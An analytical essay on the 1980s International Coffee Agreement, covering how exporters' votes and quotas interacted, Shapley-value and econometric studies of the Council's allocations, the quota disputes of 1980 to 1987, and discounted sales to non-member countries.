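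An invented example shows how this could lead to a breakdown even if nobody cared about votes. Two exporting countries, A and B, each have a quota of 4 million bags, and the price is 130 cents a pound. Without quotas, the price would be 100 cents. Country A, which has full warehouses, could then ship 6 million bags, and country B could ship 4.8 million. The coffee has already been grown, so only the revenue matters.

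| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue with 4 million bags of quota | $688 million | $688 million |
| Revenue without quotas | $794 million | $635 million |
| Smallest quota it would accept | 4.62 million bags | 3.69 million bags |

Country B prefers the existing quotas to none, and country A prefers none. To keep A in the system, B would have to give up about 620,000 bags, but B would rather end quotas than give up more than about 310,000. For both to prefer keeping quotas, they would need 8.31 million bags between them. They have only 8 million, so no division of their combined quota satisfies both.

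If the price without quotas fell to 90 cents, A would accept 4.15 million bags and B 3.32 million, and a deal would be possible. The prospect of a suspension therefore gives exporters more reason to compromise when they expect prices to fall a long way, and less when some of them have a lot of coffee to sell. The calculation covers a single year. A country that expected prices to stay low after the extra stocks were gone would accept a smaller quota.

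Importers, by contrast, usually got cheaper coffee when quotas were suspended. An importing government that cared mainly about the next year's price therefore had little reason to accept a plan it disliked, though one that supported quotas for foreign policy reasons, or to avoid later shortages, still had reason to compromise. The United States and one large ally could block new basic quotas, which under the treaty would suspend the quota system.

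The first basic quotas could have expired as early as 30 September 1986, if the Council set them for the two-year minimum. Quotas were already suspended because of high prices. They would normally have returned automatically when prices fell, but without basic quotas for the new period, Article 30 would have kept them suspended. This would explain how a dispute over market shares could delay their return until October 1987. In September 1987, Pieterse and Silvis noted that members had still not managed to decide whether to apply quotas, although coffee prices were low.

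## Whether votes brought larger quotas, and what quotas were worth

Countries that sold a lot of coffee had both more votes and larger quotas. Both depended on trade, so this would be true even if votes had no effect on quotas. Showing that quota disputes were contests over power requires evidence that countries with more votes got larger quotas than their coffee trade alone would have brought. It also requires evidence that governments wanted larger quotas partly for the votes that came with them, because a government could have used its votes to get a larger quota and still cared only about the money.

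### The 1982 allocation as a voting game

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien (1984), in *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement*, tried to model the effect of votes using the export quotas that the Council allocated in 1982. They treated the allocation as a weighted majority voting game, in which each player has a fixed number of votes and any group with enough of them can impose a decision. They assumed that members acted rationally and worked out which allocations the rules should then produce, a set that game theorists call the solution. They then tested whether the allocations that passed fell inside the solution and those that failed fell outside it.

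Including the failed proposals makes the test more demanding, since a model can easily accommodate one adopted result. But passing the test is weak evidence for the model if its solution includes most plausible divisions of the quota. A simple rule that ignored votes and gave each country its recent share of exports might also separate the adopted proposals from the failed ones.

Voting power alone also does not easily explain why any division of quotas lasted. Game theorists often look for the core, the set of divisions that no winning group could replace with one that all its members prefer. If exporters simply voted on how to divide a fixed total, the core would be empty with the votes of 1984/85. No exporter held the 334 votes needed to block a decision alone, so the others could take away any exporter's quota and share it among themselves. Another winning group could then do the same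 to the new division.

In practice the shares changed slowly. Something other than exporters' votes must have kept them stable, such as the importers' votes, the threat that a country would leave, or a general acceptance that past exports gave a country a claim to its share. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, apply this branch of game theory to the agreement's whole history. They conclude that it adapted to changing conditions but eventually failed because its membership was incomplete and its members' objectives conflicted.

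### Measuring voting power

A country's share of the votes is a poor measure of its power to decide an outcome. Bates and Lien instead used the Shapley value, which is based on every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, one member's votes bring the total up to the required majority. A member's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which its votes do this.

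Take three exporters, A with 500 votes, B with 300 and C with 200, and a required majority of 667.

| Order of joining | Votes after each step | Member that completes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 500, 800, 1,000 | B |
| A, C, B | 500, 700, 1,000 | C |
| B, A, C | 300, 800, 1,000 | A |
| B, C, A | 300, 500, 1,000 | A |
| C, A, B | 200, 700, 1,000 | A |
| C, B, A | 200, 500, 1,000 | A |

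A completes the majority in four of the six orders, so its value is two-thirds, although it has only half the votes. B and C each have a value of one-sixth, although B has 50% more votes than C. If 50 votes move from C to B, A and C together have only 650 and can no longer pass anything. A and B then each have a value of one-half, and C has a value of zero despite its 150 votes.

The general formula gives the same results without listing the orders:

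**φ = Σ (t − 1)! × (N − t)! ÷ N!**

- **φ** is the member's Shapley value.
- **N** is the number of members.
- **t** is the number of members in a winning coalition.
- The sum covers every winning coalition that would lose without the member.

About forty exporters can form more than a trillion coalitions, so Bates and Lien used an approximation.

They also acknowledged the method's main weakness, which is that it treats all orders of joining a coalition as equally likely. Coffee exporters did not form coalitions at random. The members of the African and Malagasy group voted as one, and countries that grew the same type of coffee had similar interests. Suppose that A and C in the example compete so directly that they never agree unless B joins them. B's votes are then necessary for any decision, and its value rises from one-sixth to one-half even though each country has the same number of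 votes as before. Bates and Lien address this problem in *Political Power in the International Coffee Organization*, where they ask how appropriate the Shapley value is for quotas that governments allocate politically.

The 1984/85 votes give a rough idea of what the measure implies. The calculation below covers only exporters, treats all but the three largest as very small, and compares the results with each exporter's share of a 60-million-bag quota under the 1983/84 percentages.

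| Exporter | Share of exporters' votes | Shapley value | Share of the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| Colombia | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| African and Malagasy group | 10% | 9% | 11% |

The Shapley value overstates Brazil's quota and understates those of the other two exporters. Past exports predict the quotas slightly better. If quotas had followed exports, the same vote totals, excluding basic and fixed votes, imply that Brazil would have received about 28 percent of the quota and Colombia about 16 percent. This comparison is partly circular because quotas had limited most of those exports. Three exporters are too few to show whether voting power affected quotas, but it is not obviously needed to explain their shares.

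### The equations for votes and quotas

Quotas affect exports and therefore votes, and votes may in turn affect the next quotas, so an ordinary regression of quotas on votes would mix the two effects. Bates and Lien (1985), in *On the operations of the International Coffee Agreement*, therefore estimated simultaneous equations in which votes and quotas each depend on the other. They used two-stage least squares, which first predicts the variable that is both cause and effect and then uses the prediction in place of the original. Generalized least squares gave almost the same estimates.

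In their model, which simplified the treaty for practical reasons, votes adjusted after one year. The 1976 agreement, still in force in 1982, used a four-year average, and quotas had applied in only the last of the four years that determined the 1982 votes. A change in a country's quota for 1980/81 could therefore have only about a quarter of its eventual effect on the 1982 votes.

Bates and Lien conceded that the lag might be unrealistic, but argued that the results should hold anyway because market shares were stable in the short run. That is a fair defense of the estimates, though the same stability makes it hard to identify causes. If the same countries are large exporters from one year to the next, votes and quotas will predict each other whether or not one causes the other.

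In one respect 1982 was a good year to study, because most of the exports used to calculate that year's votes had taken place in an open market, and the quotas of the time had not yet had much influence on the votes. But open-market exports also gave a country a claim to a larger quota, since the 1976 treaty's formula for basic quotas could count them. Successful exporters could therefore have gained both votes and quota even if votes had no effect on quotas.

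The voting rule is another simplification. In their definition of the Shapley value, a coalition wins with more than two-thirds of the total votes, but the treaty required two-thirds of the votes cast by exporters and two-thirds of those cast by importers. If we apply the definition to exporters alone, it leaves out the importers, who could reject any division. If we apply it to all 2,000 votes, the importers could pass a plan with only 334 exporter votes, about half of what the treaty required.

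One reader of the 1985 paper asked whether it should report other versions of the model. Bates and Lien refused, arguing that their equations followed the organization's rules and that other equations would describe a different institution. Their argument seems too strong. The treaty did specify how exports became votes, though not with a one-year lag. But it had no rule that a country with more voting power should receive more quota. That link was a hypothesis about behavior, and Bates and Lien needed to compare it with the obvious alternative, that quotas followed exports or productive capacity.

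They were more cautious about the R² of their equations, which usually measures how much variation a regression explains. They warned that it did not have its usual meaning here because the predicted values themselves contained random error.

A positive estimate from this design could mean that votes brought larger quotas, or that past exports brought both votes and quotas. Any further estimates from the same period would have the same problem, including those in the pair's later article, *Political Behavior in the Coffee Agreement* (1987). To isolate the effect of votes, a study would need countries whose votes changed for reasons unrelated to their coffee.

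### A model that fits by construction

Coggins instead asked whether the Council's decisions look like those of a single decision-maker with consistent aims. In his model, the Council chooses quotas to maximize a sum over all its members, weighted by their votes. The sum includes the logarithm of each exporter's profits and the logarithm of each importer's consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Because of the logarithms, a ten percent gain counts equally for a rich member and a poor one with the same number of votes.

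Coggins combined the exporters into the four coffee groups and the importers into three regions, and used data for 1984/85. He had estimates of how supply and demand responded to price, but not of the exporters' costs. To find the costs, he assumed that the observed quotas were the best possible under his formula and solved four equations for the four unknown costs. He then confirmed that the formula, with those costs, produced the observed quotas.

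The model's perfect fit to the data is therefore no evidence that votes determined quotas. The same procedure could fit equally well with equal weights instead of votes, but with different costs. Coggins says the formula is not meant to imitate the Council's voting procedure. The model also cannot explain why one country did better than another within the same coffee group.

The only outside check on the model is its projection of the market without quotas. It projects a free-market price of $85 a bag, compared with the $172 observed in 1984/85. Coggins found that the model's projections matched the market after 1989 reasonably well. This comparison mainly tests the supply and demand curves, and tests the voting weights only indirectly.

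The cost estimates are also seriously flawed, because they make exporters' total costs negative. At the observed price, Coggins's demand equations imply sales of about 59.6 million bags, worth $10.3 billion, but he reports exporters' profits of $17.6 billion. Profits exceed sales because the first bags each exporter produces have negative costs in his equations. His comparison with a pure exporters' cartel, which would have charged $401 a bag, uses the same equations. The voting weights come from the agreement, but their effect in his formula also depends on the estimated profits.

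Coggins's description of the procedure may be more informative than the model. He says a handful of the larger members drafted the annual quota proposal before the whole Council voted on it. Those members could have influenced the result more than their votes suggest, so a study of formal voting power might miss much of large members' power.

### What quotas were worth to each country

If governments wanted quotas for the money, we would expect their positions to follow their likely gains and losses. Akiyama and Varangis estimated these by running their World Bank model of the coffee market with and without quotas. They measured export revenue in constant 1985 dollars and assumed that sales to countries outside the agreement earned 30 percent less. The percentages below show how much of each exporter's revenue under quotas came from the quota system. A negative percentage means the exporter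 would have earned more without it.

| Exporter | Simulation, 1981–85 | Projection, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World | −0.5% | +3.3% |
| Brazil | +2.4% | +7.1% |
| El Salvador | +2.1% | +20.0% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | +1.8% | +19.5% |
| Guatemala | −1.6% | +11.0% |
| Costa Rica | −5.5% | −14.3% |
| Indonesia | −7.8% | −39.0% |
| Philippines | −16.2% | −25.7% |

Most small exporters would have earned more without quotas in 1981–85, while Brazil, Colombia and Côte d'Ivoire were among the few that gained from them. Market share explains much of this difference. If Brazil supplies 30 percent of the market and exports one percent more while other countries' exports stay the same, world supply rises by 0.3 percent. With the demand elasticity of −0.19, the price then falls by about 1.6 percent, so Brazil earns less. If a country with one percent of the market does the same, the price falls by only about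 0.05 percent, and the country keeps nearly all the revenue from its extra exports. Brazil therefore had a reason to support export limits that was unrelated to its votes.

If the simulation includes 1986, when prices rose, even Brazil and Colombia would have earned more without the quotas of 1981–85. Those quotas had forced exporters to build up stocks, which reached 33 million bags by the end of 1985, against 22 million in the simulation without quotas. Selling these stocks after the drought held prices down. Without the earlier quotas, the 1986 price would have been 24 percent higher.

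For the 1990s, costs and productive capacity mattered more. Akiyama and Varangis expected countries such as Indonesia and Costa Rica to export more throughout the decade if quotas ended, even at low prices. Colombia, Guatemala and Kenya could export more at first, but low prices would later reduce their capacity. Côte d'Ivoire, El Salvador and Ethiopia barely had enough coffee to fill their quotas, so they would export less and at lower prices. Brazil would also export more without quotas, but it would lose more from the lower price than it gained from the extra exports.

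Indonesia's projected loss was $1.8 billion over the eleven years, or about $165 million a year. A loss of that size was reason enough to demand a larger quota, whether or not the government cared about votes. Indonesia had one of the strongest financial reasons to oppose the existing division of quotas, even though its 45 votes in 1984/85 made it the fourth-largest vote holder among exporters.

These estimates measure revenue, but governments may have cared about something closer to profit. A country that sells less coffee at a higher price also spends less on production, so revenue can understate what it gains from quotas. Akiyama and Varangis tried to calculate the full economic gains for each country and found it too difficult. They also assumed that governments would keep their production policies if quotas ended. In the projections, the benefits of quotas came mostly in the early 1990s,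 and by the late 1990s exporters as a group earned more without them. A government that needed money quickly would therefore have valued the system more than the eleven-year totals suggest.

### Who received the money

Higher export revenue did not necessarily reach farmers. Bohman and Jarvis (1999) argue in *The International Coffee Agreement: a Tax on Coffee Producers and Consumers?* that quotas should have lowered the price growers received, and their statistical analysis supports this for most producing countries.

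A quota limits how much coffee a country can sell but doesn't reduce the number of coffee trees. Suppose that importing members pay 130 cents a pound, but a country can sell them only part of its crop. If farmers received the full price, they would grow still more coffee that nobody could export under the quota. A government can discourage this with an export tax that cuts the farm price to, say, 80 cents, and keep the difference. Or it can give export rights to private firms, which buy from farmers at 80 cents and sell abroad at 130. In both cases the right to export is worth 50 cents a pound to whoever holds it.

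Bohman and Jarvis found that governments, and the exporters they gave quota rights, captured most of the income that farmers lost. Small farmers grow most of the coffee in most of these countries, so quotas probably made incomes there less equal. Akiyama and Varangis also mention reports that many governments kept coffee taxes high to prevent surplus stocks.

This strengthens the financial explanation of the quota disputes. The governments that negotiated the quotas could collect much of the gain themselves or decide which firms received it, so they had reason to want a larger quota even if their farmers would have earned more under a free market. Estimates of national gains and losses may therefore not predict how governments behaved.

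Stability may have partly compensated farmers. In *Responding to the Coffee Crisis*, Mehta and Chavas find that the agreement disconnected Brazilian farm prices from world prices in the short run, but that its stable environment helped producers respond to prices in the long run.

### Money or votes

A larger quota's immediate financial value was much easier to see than the value of the votes. One more percentage point of basic quota could bring a country about 393,000 more bags a year, worth about $68 million at the 1984/85 price of $172 a bag. If the country would otherwise have sold those bags outside the agreement at a 30 percent discount, it gained about $20 million a year. The same quota increase brought fewer than six votes out of 1,000, and those took more than four years to arrive.

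Those votes would have been valuable mainly if they helped the country win more quota. Suppose, generously, that each additional percentage point of exporters' votes brought one more point of basic quota. The original one-point gain in quota would then add 0.57 of a point to the country's share of the votes, and so 0.57 of a point to its basic quota in the next round. If this continued indefinitely, the total gain would approach 2.35 points. If votes were only a quarter as effective, the next round would add 0.14 of a point and the total would approach 1.17. But the 1983 agreement ran for six years, barely long enough for one round.

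Money is therefore enough to explain why governments sought larger quotas in the 1980s. Votes may still have affected which governments succeeded, and some may have valued votes for prestige or for influence over other Council decisions.

A change in votes that had nothing to do with coffee would be a better test of their effect. The treaty could produce one when a new exporter joined. With 37 exporting members, each had four basic votes, or 148 in total, but a 38th member reduced this to three each, or 114 in total. The 34 votes this freed went to exporters in proportion to their trade. Overall, a country with 30 percent of exports gained about nine votes, while one with one percent lost a fraction of a vote. If voting power brought quota, the largest exporters' shares should have tended to rise after such a change. The effect might be too small to detect, but a country's coffee exports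 would not explain it.

Finding out whether governments wanted larger quotas for the votes requires different evidence. In the 1960s, special allowances let some countries export more coffee without gaining votes. The fact that these countries used the allowances shows only that the extra exports were worth having. Stronger evidence would be a government that turned down a large allowance without votes in favor of a smaller quota increase that came with votes.

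Sales in 1986 and 1987, when quotas were suspended, could also help show whether governments valued votes, because only exports to importing members counted toward them. A government that accepted a lower price to sell to members may have wanted the votes, although it may also have wanted a better export record for the next quota negotiation.

Another approach is to predict each country's position from its income alone and look for exceptions. Bohman and Jarvis (1990) made such predictions in *The International Coffee Agreement: Economics of the Nonmember Market* for proposals to put sales outside the agreement under quota, and calculated that many exporters should oppose the change unless they received a large share of the new quotas. If countries with similar amounts of money at stake took different positions, and the differences matched what each stood to gain in votes, that would be evidence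 for the power motive. Governments' instructions to their delegations would be more direct evidence, especially where they ranked proposals by their effect on votes as well as on export earnings.

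## The disputes over quota shares, 1980 to 1988

Exporters bargained over their quota shares throughout the 1980s, most importantly in 1980, 1984 and 1987. Each time, they negotiated percentages among themselves, then needed two-thirds of both the exporters' and the importers' votes to adopt the result. The 1976 and 1983 agreements had formulas that should have made much of this bargaining unnecessary, but Pieterse and Silvis report that members never let the formulas decide the shares automatically. The Council therefore did not follow the treaty's 70/30 division between basic quotas and stocks in practice. Instead, exporters renegotiated the shares each year and mostly kept the old ones.

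### The return of quotas in 1980

In 1980 eight Latin American exporters, including Brazil and Colombia, were trying to support falling coffee prices through a joint company called Pancafé. In September the importing members agreed to bring back quotas if Pancafé stopped operating.

Brazil wanted quotas to return on the terms of the 1976 agreement. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró report in *Mild arabica coffee trade at a time of market regulation* that these terms did not suit Mexico, Colombia, India, Ethiopia or the five Central American countries, which had planted more coffee while prices were high. Costa Rica and Mexico led the Other Milds producers, with support from Peru, Ecuador and the Dominican Republic. They wanted larger quotas for mild coffee and separate prices for better grades.

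Together these countries had 186 votes, more than the Colombian Milds group. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró take this figure from a report by Costa Rica's coffee institute, so at least one government's officials were counting votes. These countries could make a deal harder to reach, but if everyone voted they needed 334 votes to block a decision, so they had to find allies with another 148.

The compromise let each country use the better of two periods, 1968 to 1972 or 1976 to 1978. In an invented example, country A exported 10 million bags a year in the early period and 6 million in the later one, while country B exported 5 million and then 8 million. A's share of their combined quota would be 67 percent based on the early period and 43 percent based on the later one. If each country used its better period, A would get 56 percent, based on 10 million bags for A and 8 million for B. Brazil was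 in A's position, because the frost of 1975 had cut its output in the later period.

Angola made the deal easier because civil war had reduced its exports so much that it could not fill its quota. It agreed to a smaller one, and other countries took up the difference. Brazil was rebuilding its stocks and declared that it would not ship its full quota, which left more for the others. Countries with growing production could therefore get more quota without any country giving up coffee it was able to sell.

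The Council set the first year's total at 57.4 million bags but had reduced it to 51.4 million by the year's end. For a country with ten percent of the quota, that reduction meant 600,000 fewer bags, slightly more than it would have lost if its share had fallen to nine percent.

### The basic quotas of 1984

The Council had to agree on new basic quotas by 30 September 1984, but Costa Rica was complaining about its share well before then. In 1983 President Luis Alberto Monge warned the American ambassador that a smaller quota could threaten social peace in his country. Civil wars were spreading in Central America, and the warning appealed to Washington's fear of communism, but it did not bring a substantial increase. Costa Rica received a quota of 1,211,284 bags and had about the same amount left to sell outside the agreement at a discount.

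The new basic quotas changed little. Pieterse and Silvis list the shares of seven large exporters before and after the deadline:

| Exporter | 1982/83 | 1983/84 | 1984/85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30.3% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Colombia | 16.3% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 7.3% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Indonesia | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| El Salvador | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Mexico | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
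| Guatemala | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

Of these seven countries, Côte d'Ivoire gained half a point, or about 300,000 bags a year, and Indonesia gained a tenth of a point. The other five countries' shares did not change. The remaining exporters must therefore have lost 0.6 of a point between them.

The timing helped Brazil because its crop had almost doubled, from 16.2 million bags in 1982/83 to 30.4 million in 1983/84, and its competitors could not easily argue that it was holding quota it could not use. That argument was much stronger two years later, after the drought.

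### Four standards for a fair share

Exporters could defend very different quotas as fair, depending on what they measured.

| Standard | Exporters it helped in the mid-1980s | Exporters it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Historical exports | Brazil and Colombia | Indonesia, Costa Rica, Honduras and India, whose production had grown |
| Recent production | Indonesia, Costa Rica, Honduras and India | Brazil, especially after a drought |
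| Stocks | Countries with a lot of unsold coffee, apparently including Colombia | Brazil, and countries with poor storage such as Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| Dependence on coffee earnings | Burundi, Uganda, El Salvador and Rwanda | Brazil, Indonesia, India and Mexico |

Basing quotas on historical exports kept shares stable but rewarded countries for having been large exporters. Recent production was closer to what each country could supply, but Brazil's harvests varied so much that its share would depend heavily on which years were counted.

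Production figures for Brazil and Indonesia show how much the choice of years mattered. The two countries together had 35.1 percent of the quota in 1984/85. The table divides this share between them in proportion to production, without deducting domestic consumption.

| Basis for dividing the 35.1 percent | Brazil | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual shares in 1984/85 | 30.5% | 4.6% |
| The 1982/83 crop | 26.4% | 8.7% |
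| The 1985/86 crop | 29.6% | 5.5% |
| Average of the four crops from 1982/83 to 1985/86 | 28.5% | 6.6% |

Indonesia gets more than its actual share in every case, so it had a real complaint, but the gain ranges from less than one percentage point to more than four.

Brazil once held about 80 percent of the world's stored coffee. Pieterse and Silvis write that it could make other exporters cooperate by threatening to sell it. By the 1980s other countries held a much larger share of the stocks. Foli reports that American officials expected the 1976 agreement's stock rule to reduce Brazil's market share from 38 to 31 percent. Brazil's market share did fall to about 31 percent, although members never applied the rule automatically.

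A standard based on stocks did not suit all of Brazil's competitors either. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró point out that washed Arabica in parchment, the form in which it leaves the wet mill, keeps for only six to eight months, while unwashed coffee keeps for years. Mexico and Central America could therefore produce more than their quotas and still hold only small stocks.

Basing quota shares on dependence on coffee would have changed them most radically. In 1985 coffee brought in 97 percent of Burundi's export earnings, 94 percent of Uganda's and 73 percent of El Salvador's, but only 10 percent of Brazil's and about 3 percent of Indonesia's, India's and Mexico's. This standard would have hurt both Brazil and several of the expanding producers, which may be why it played little part in the disputes of 1986 and 1987.

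### The dissidents of 1986

In early 1986, when prices were at an eight-year high, exporters supported suspending quotas. According to *Coffee Producers Support Lifting of Export Limits* in the Los Angeles Times, the exporters' spokesman, Jorio Dauster of Brazil, said they were ready to suspend quotas at once if the controls on shipments stayed in place. The argument over shares began while exporters could sell as much as they liked, and it was about the quotas that would apply when prices fell again.

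In April 1986 Colombia led the demands for larger quotas. By September seven exporters, known as the dissidents, were asking for a larger share of the market. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró identify the dissidents with the Other Milds producers and say they wanted the Council to reallocate quotas according to how much coffee each country had available to export. Colombia accepted this proposal, but Brazil rejected it.

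The votes explain why neither side could win. Pieterse and Silvis list the votes in force in June 1986. Coggins gives the same figures for 1984/85, but the Council recalculated votes every October, so the figures probably belong to 1985/86 and reflect exports from 1981 to 1984. Nine Other Milds producers had 215 votes between them, while Peru and the Dominican Republic had temporarily lost their voting rights. Any seven of these countries therefore had at most 187 votes, too few to block a plan that the other exporters supported.

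The dissidents had stronger allies among the importers, who also wanted Brazil's share to fall. The United States and West Germany together had enough votes to block any plan that kept the old shares. But importers could not impose a new division, because Brazil and one large exporting ally could block it.

Each side could therefore block the other's plan but not pass its own, and quotas stayed suspended even after prices had fallen far enough for them to be reinstated.

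### Brazil's case for its share

Brazil's first argument was that its difficulties were temporary. The Los Angeles Times quotes Paulo Graciano, president of the Brazilian Coffee Institute, telling the Council in April 1986 that countries asking for more quota had some accumulated stocks but would not be able to fill larger quotas later, when Brazil's production was normal again. He was right that Brazil would recover. Its crop fell to 11.2 million bags after the drought, but by early 1987 traders expected more than 26 million from the next crop. His claim about the other countries was weaker, because some of their coffee came from trees planted in the late 1970s, which would go on bearing for decades.

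Brazilians also argued that their country alone had made sacrifices for the agreement, by holding back coffee while others expanded. This was largely true of the 1960s. Brazil stored most of the surplus, and Foli reports that its government paid growers to destroy 1.7 billion of the country's 4.1 billion coffee trees between 1962 and 1967. Brazil's share of basic quotas fell from 39.5 percent in the 1962 treaty to 30.5 percent in 1984/85.

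The claim is much less convincing for the 1980s. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró studied exports from Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica between 1949 and 2010, taking account of distance, the size of the exporter's crop and the importer's income. Under the 1976 and 1983 agreements, Brazil exported less to importing members than these factors predicted. Costa Rica also exported less than predicted under all four agreements, while Colombia exported more than predicted for most of the period. The method cannot fully separate the effect of the agreements from other changes in trade with importing members. Still, the results suggest that Brazil did sacrifice exports but was not the only country to do so.

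Brazil's restraint also raised the prices it received. In Akiyama and Varangis's simulation of 1981–85, Brazil gained slightly from quotas while Indonesia lost. Brazil could fairly claim credit for its earlier sacrifices, but by the 1980s some of its competitors had stronger grounds for complaint than it did.

### The American position

For the first time in the agreement's history, importers tried to influence how exporters divided the quota. They had previously left this to the exporters.

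Allen Wallis, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in 1986 that quotas should follow each exporter's available supply and that the Council should quickly pass unused quotas to other exporters. He objected that some exporters could barely fill their quotas while others, including countries important to the United States, could not sell all their coffee to members. Importers also had a practical reason to want a smaller share for Brazil, because frosts and droughts there had caused the largest price jumps.

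The American position was not entirely neutral. Wallis complained that exporters' bargaining did not reflect "the political interests of consuming countries", and wanted them to count alongside competitiveness. American interests also conflicted, because Brazil owed large debts to American banks and needed its export earnings to pay them.

The European Coffee Federation proposed another standard, under which importers would draw up "shopping lists" of the coffees they preferred and the Council would base quotas on them. This would have reduced Brazil's exports in favor of Colombian coffee and Other Milds.

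### The failed talks of early 1987

When the Council met in February 1987, prices were already below the old target range. Exporters wanted quotas immediately and were prepared to let them lapse if no lasting agreement followed. They also asked to raise the target range from 120–140 cents a pound to 134–154. Importers refused temporary quotas without a firm commitment on how to divide later ones.

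Reuters' *Coffee May Fall More Before New Quota Talks* describes the dispute as it stood when the talks collapsed. Importers wanted "objective criteria" such as average exports and stocks to determine the shares. They were willing to negotiate the details, but not to return to a system in which exporters traded percentages while importers waited in the corridors. They also thought that rewarding exporters for holding stocks would encourage them to keep coffee in reserve for a future shortage.

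Dauster, by then president of the Brazilian Coffee Institute, answered that different objective criteria produced different shares. The production figures for Brazil and Indonesia support him. A formula could make the calculation predictable, but members still had to negotiate which formula to use and which years to count. Dauster did want the Council to consider some criteria, namely stocks and exports to both members and non-members, with a set proportion of the quota reflecting stocks. He also denied that Brazil could dictate policy to other exporters, and the vote totals are consistent with this.

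The failure was expensive for exporters. Coffee for May delivery in New York fell 15.59 cents in one day, or about an eighth, to 108 cents a pound. Suppose a deal would have kept the price at its earlier level, and Brazil exported the same amount each year with or without quotas. Brazil could then have given up almost four points of its 30 percent market share without earning less that year, because the higher price would have made up for the smaller share.

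Brazil could hope to sell more without quotas once its large new crop arrived. Dauster told producers not to panic and said it was "time to go and sell coffee". Brazil may also have expected a better offer later, or feared that any concession would become the starting point for the next negotiation. The price fall doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

### The settlement of October 1987

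Some delegates had expected falling prices to force a compromise, and most thought quotas were unlikely before October. In October 1987 the members agreed on a total quota of 58 million bags for the coffee year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee Producers Cut Export Quota in Bid to Stabilize Prices*. By January 1988 automatic cuts had reduced the quota to 55.5 million because the price was still below 120 cents.

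We cannot tell from the agreed total how the members divided it, or whether Brazil or the dissidents gave way. Prices did not recover quickly either. The indicator price in January 1988 was 114.91 cents, almost the same as the 15-day average when the talks failed in March 1987. Members agreed on another quota, of 56 million bags, for 1988/89, but the Other Milds producers were demanding larger shares again in 1989.

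### Income, future shares and votes

None of the negotiators quoted in these accounts said they hoped to gain votes. Graciano and Dauster talked about Brazil's production and sales, Monge about social peace, and Wallis about available supply. In 1980 the Other Milds producers treated their votes as a means of getting more quota. Pieterse and Silvis, who interviewed staff and national representatives at the organization, concluded that members mainly wanted to maximize their export revenues.

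This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because governments that wanted more influence had little reason to say so to journalists or rivals.

The disputes were about how later quotas would be set as well as immediate income. In 1987 most exporters wanted quotas at once, even without a lasting formula, because they needed higher prices. Importers would have accepted a formula for future quotas that did not take effect immediately. They were trying to control later allocations, and so was Brazil when it resisted their criteria. This control depended on which standard the members adopted and required no extra votes, and a country could benefit from a favorable standard for years.

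Exporters' handling of unused quotas also suggests that they were concerned with future shares rather than votes. Pieterse and Silvis report that exporters were reluctant to declare shortfalls because doing so weakened their position in the next quota negotiation. Hiding a shortfall could help a country defend its existing share, but it would have done very little for the country's votes, which depended on the coffee it actually shipped.

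## Sales to countries outside the agreement

An exporter that had filled its quota could legally sell more coffee to any country outside the agreement. Article 29 of the 1983 agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition) divided the world into a quota market of importing members and a non-quota market of everyone else. Under Article 44, exports to non-members did not count against quotas. By 1984/85 these sales had reached 11.4 million bags, about a sixth of members' exports, at prices far below what importing members paid.

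### How the second market grew

Non-members took only 6.1 percent of world coffee imports in 1961, according to Pieterse and Silvis. The first two agreements left some of these sales outside the quotas to build demand in countries where people drank little coffee, such as those in the Eastern Bloc and the Middle East. Between 1973 and 1980 exporters could sell as much as they liked anywhere, so members and non-members paid the same price. Their prices diverged after quotas returned in October 1980.

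By then, trees planted during the boom of the late 1970s were starting to bear. An exporter that had filled its quota could store its next bag, sell it at home or sell it to a non-member. It could not get the members' price for that bag, so even a low outside offer was worth taking if it exceeded the value of keeping the coffee. Costa Rica and Guatemala had poor storage, and from 1982 many exporters urgently needed foreign currency to service their debts. Exporters competed for the same few customers, which pushed the price down further.

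| Exporter | Sales to non-members, 1980/81 (thousand bags) | Sales to non-members, 1984/85 (thousand bags) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 366 | 2,571 |
| Brazil | 2,476 | 1,818 |
| Guatemala | 119 | 1,258 |
| Mexico | 69 | 1,026 |
| Costa Rica | 263 | 887 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 627 | 90 |
| All exporting members | 7,793 | 11,400 |

The growth came mostly from countries that wanted larger quotas. Indonesia sold seven times as much outside the agreement as it had four years earlier, while Brazil and Côte d'Ivoire sold less. (Pieterse and Silvis also give 2.3 million bags for Brazil in 1984/85, but the totals in their table imply 1.8 million.) The Eastern Bloc bought an estimated 4.3 million bags in 1984/85.

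The discounts were large:

| Period | Coffee | Members' price per pound | Non-members' price per pound | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | All types | 125 cents | 95 cents | 24% |
| 1983 | All types | 126 cents | 79 cents | 38% |
| 1981–88 | Indonesian | 109 cents | 56 cents | 49% |

The Indonesian prices come from Bohman, as cited by Pichop and Kemegue. Those years include about 20 months without quotas. If the averages include those months, the discount under quotas was even larger. Pieterse and Silvis put the average non-member price at half the members' price by mid-1984. Akiyama and Varangis assumed a 30 percent discount when they estimated what quotas cost each exporter. That discount fits 1982 and 1983 taken together but looks too small for Indonesia, so they may have underestimated Indonesia's losses.

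### What quotas did to the two prices

The discount measures how much less non-members paid than members, but it doesn't show whether either group paid more than it would have without quotas. In *National Interests in International Commodity Agreements*, Herrmann (1989) used an econometric model of the world coffee market, a set of equations fitted to past data, to estimate the single price that would have applied without quotas in 1982 and 1983. He then compared that price with what members and non-members actually paid.

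| Average for 1982 and 1983 | Actual | Without quotas | Effect of quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' price per tonne | $2,774 | $2,130 | +30.2% |
| Non-members' price per tonne | $1,912 | $2,130 | −10.2% |
| Members' imports (thousand tonnes) | 3,337 | 3,605 | −7.4% |
| Non-members' imports (thousand tonnes) | 591 | 582 | +1.5% |
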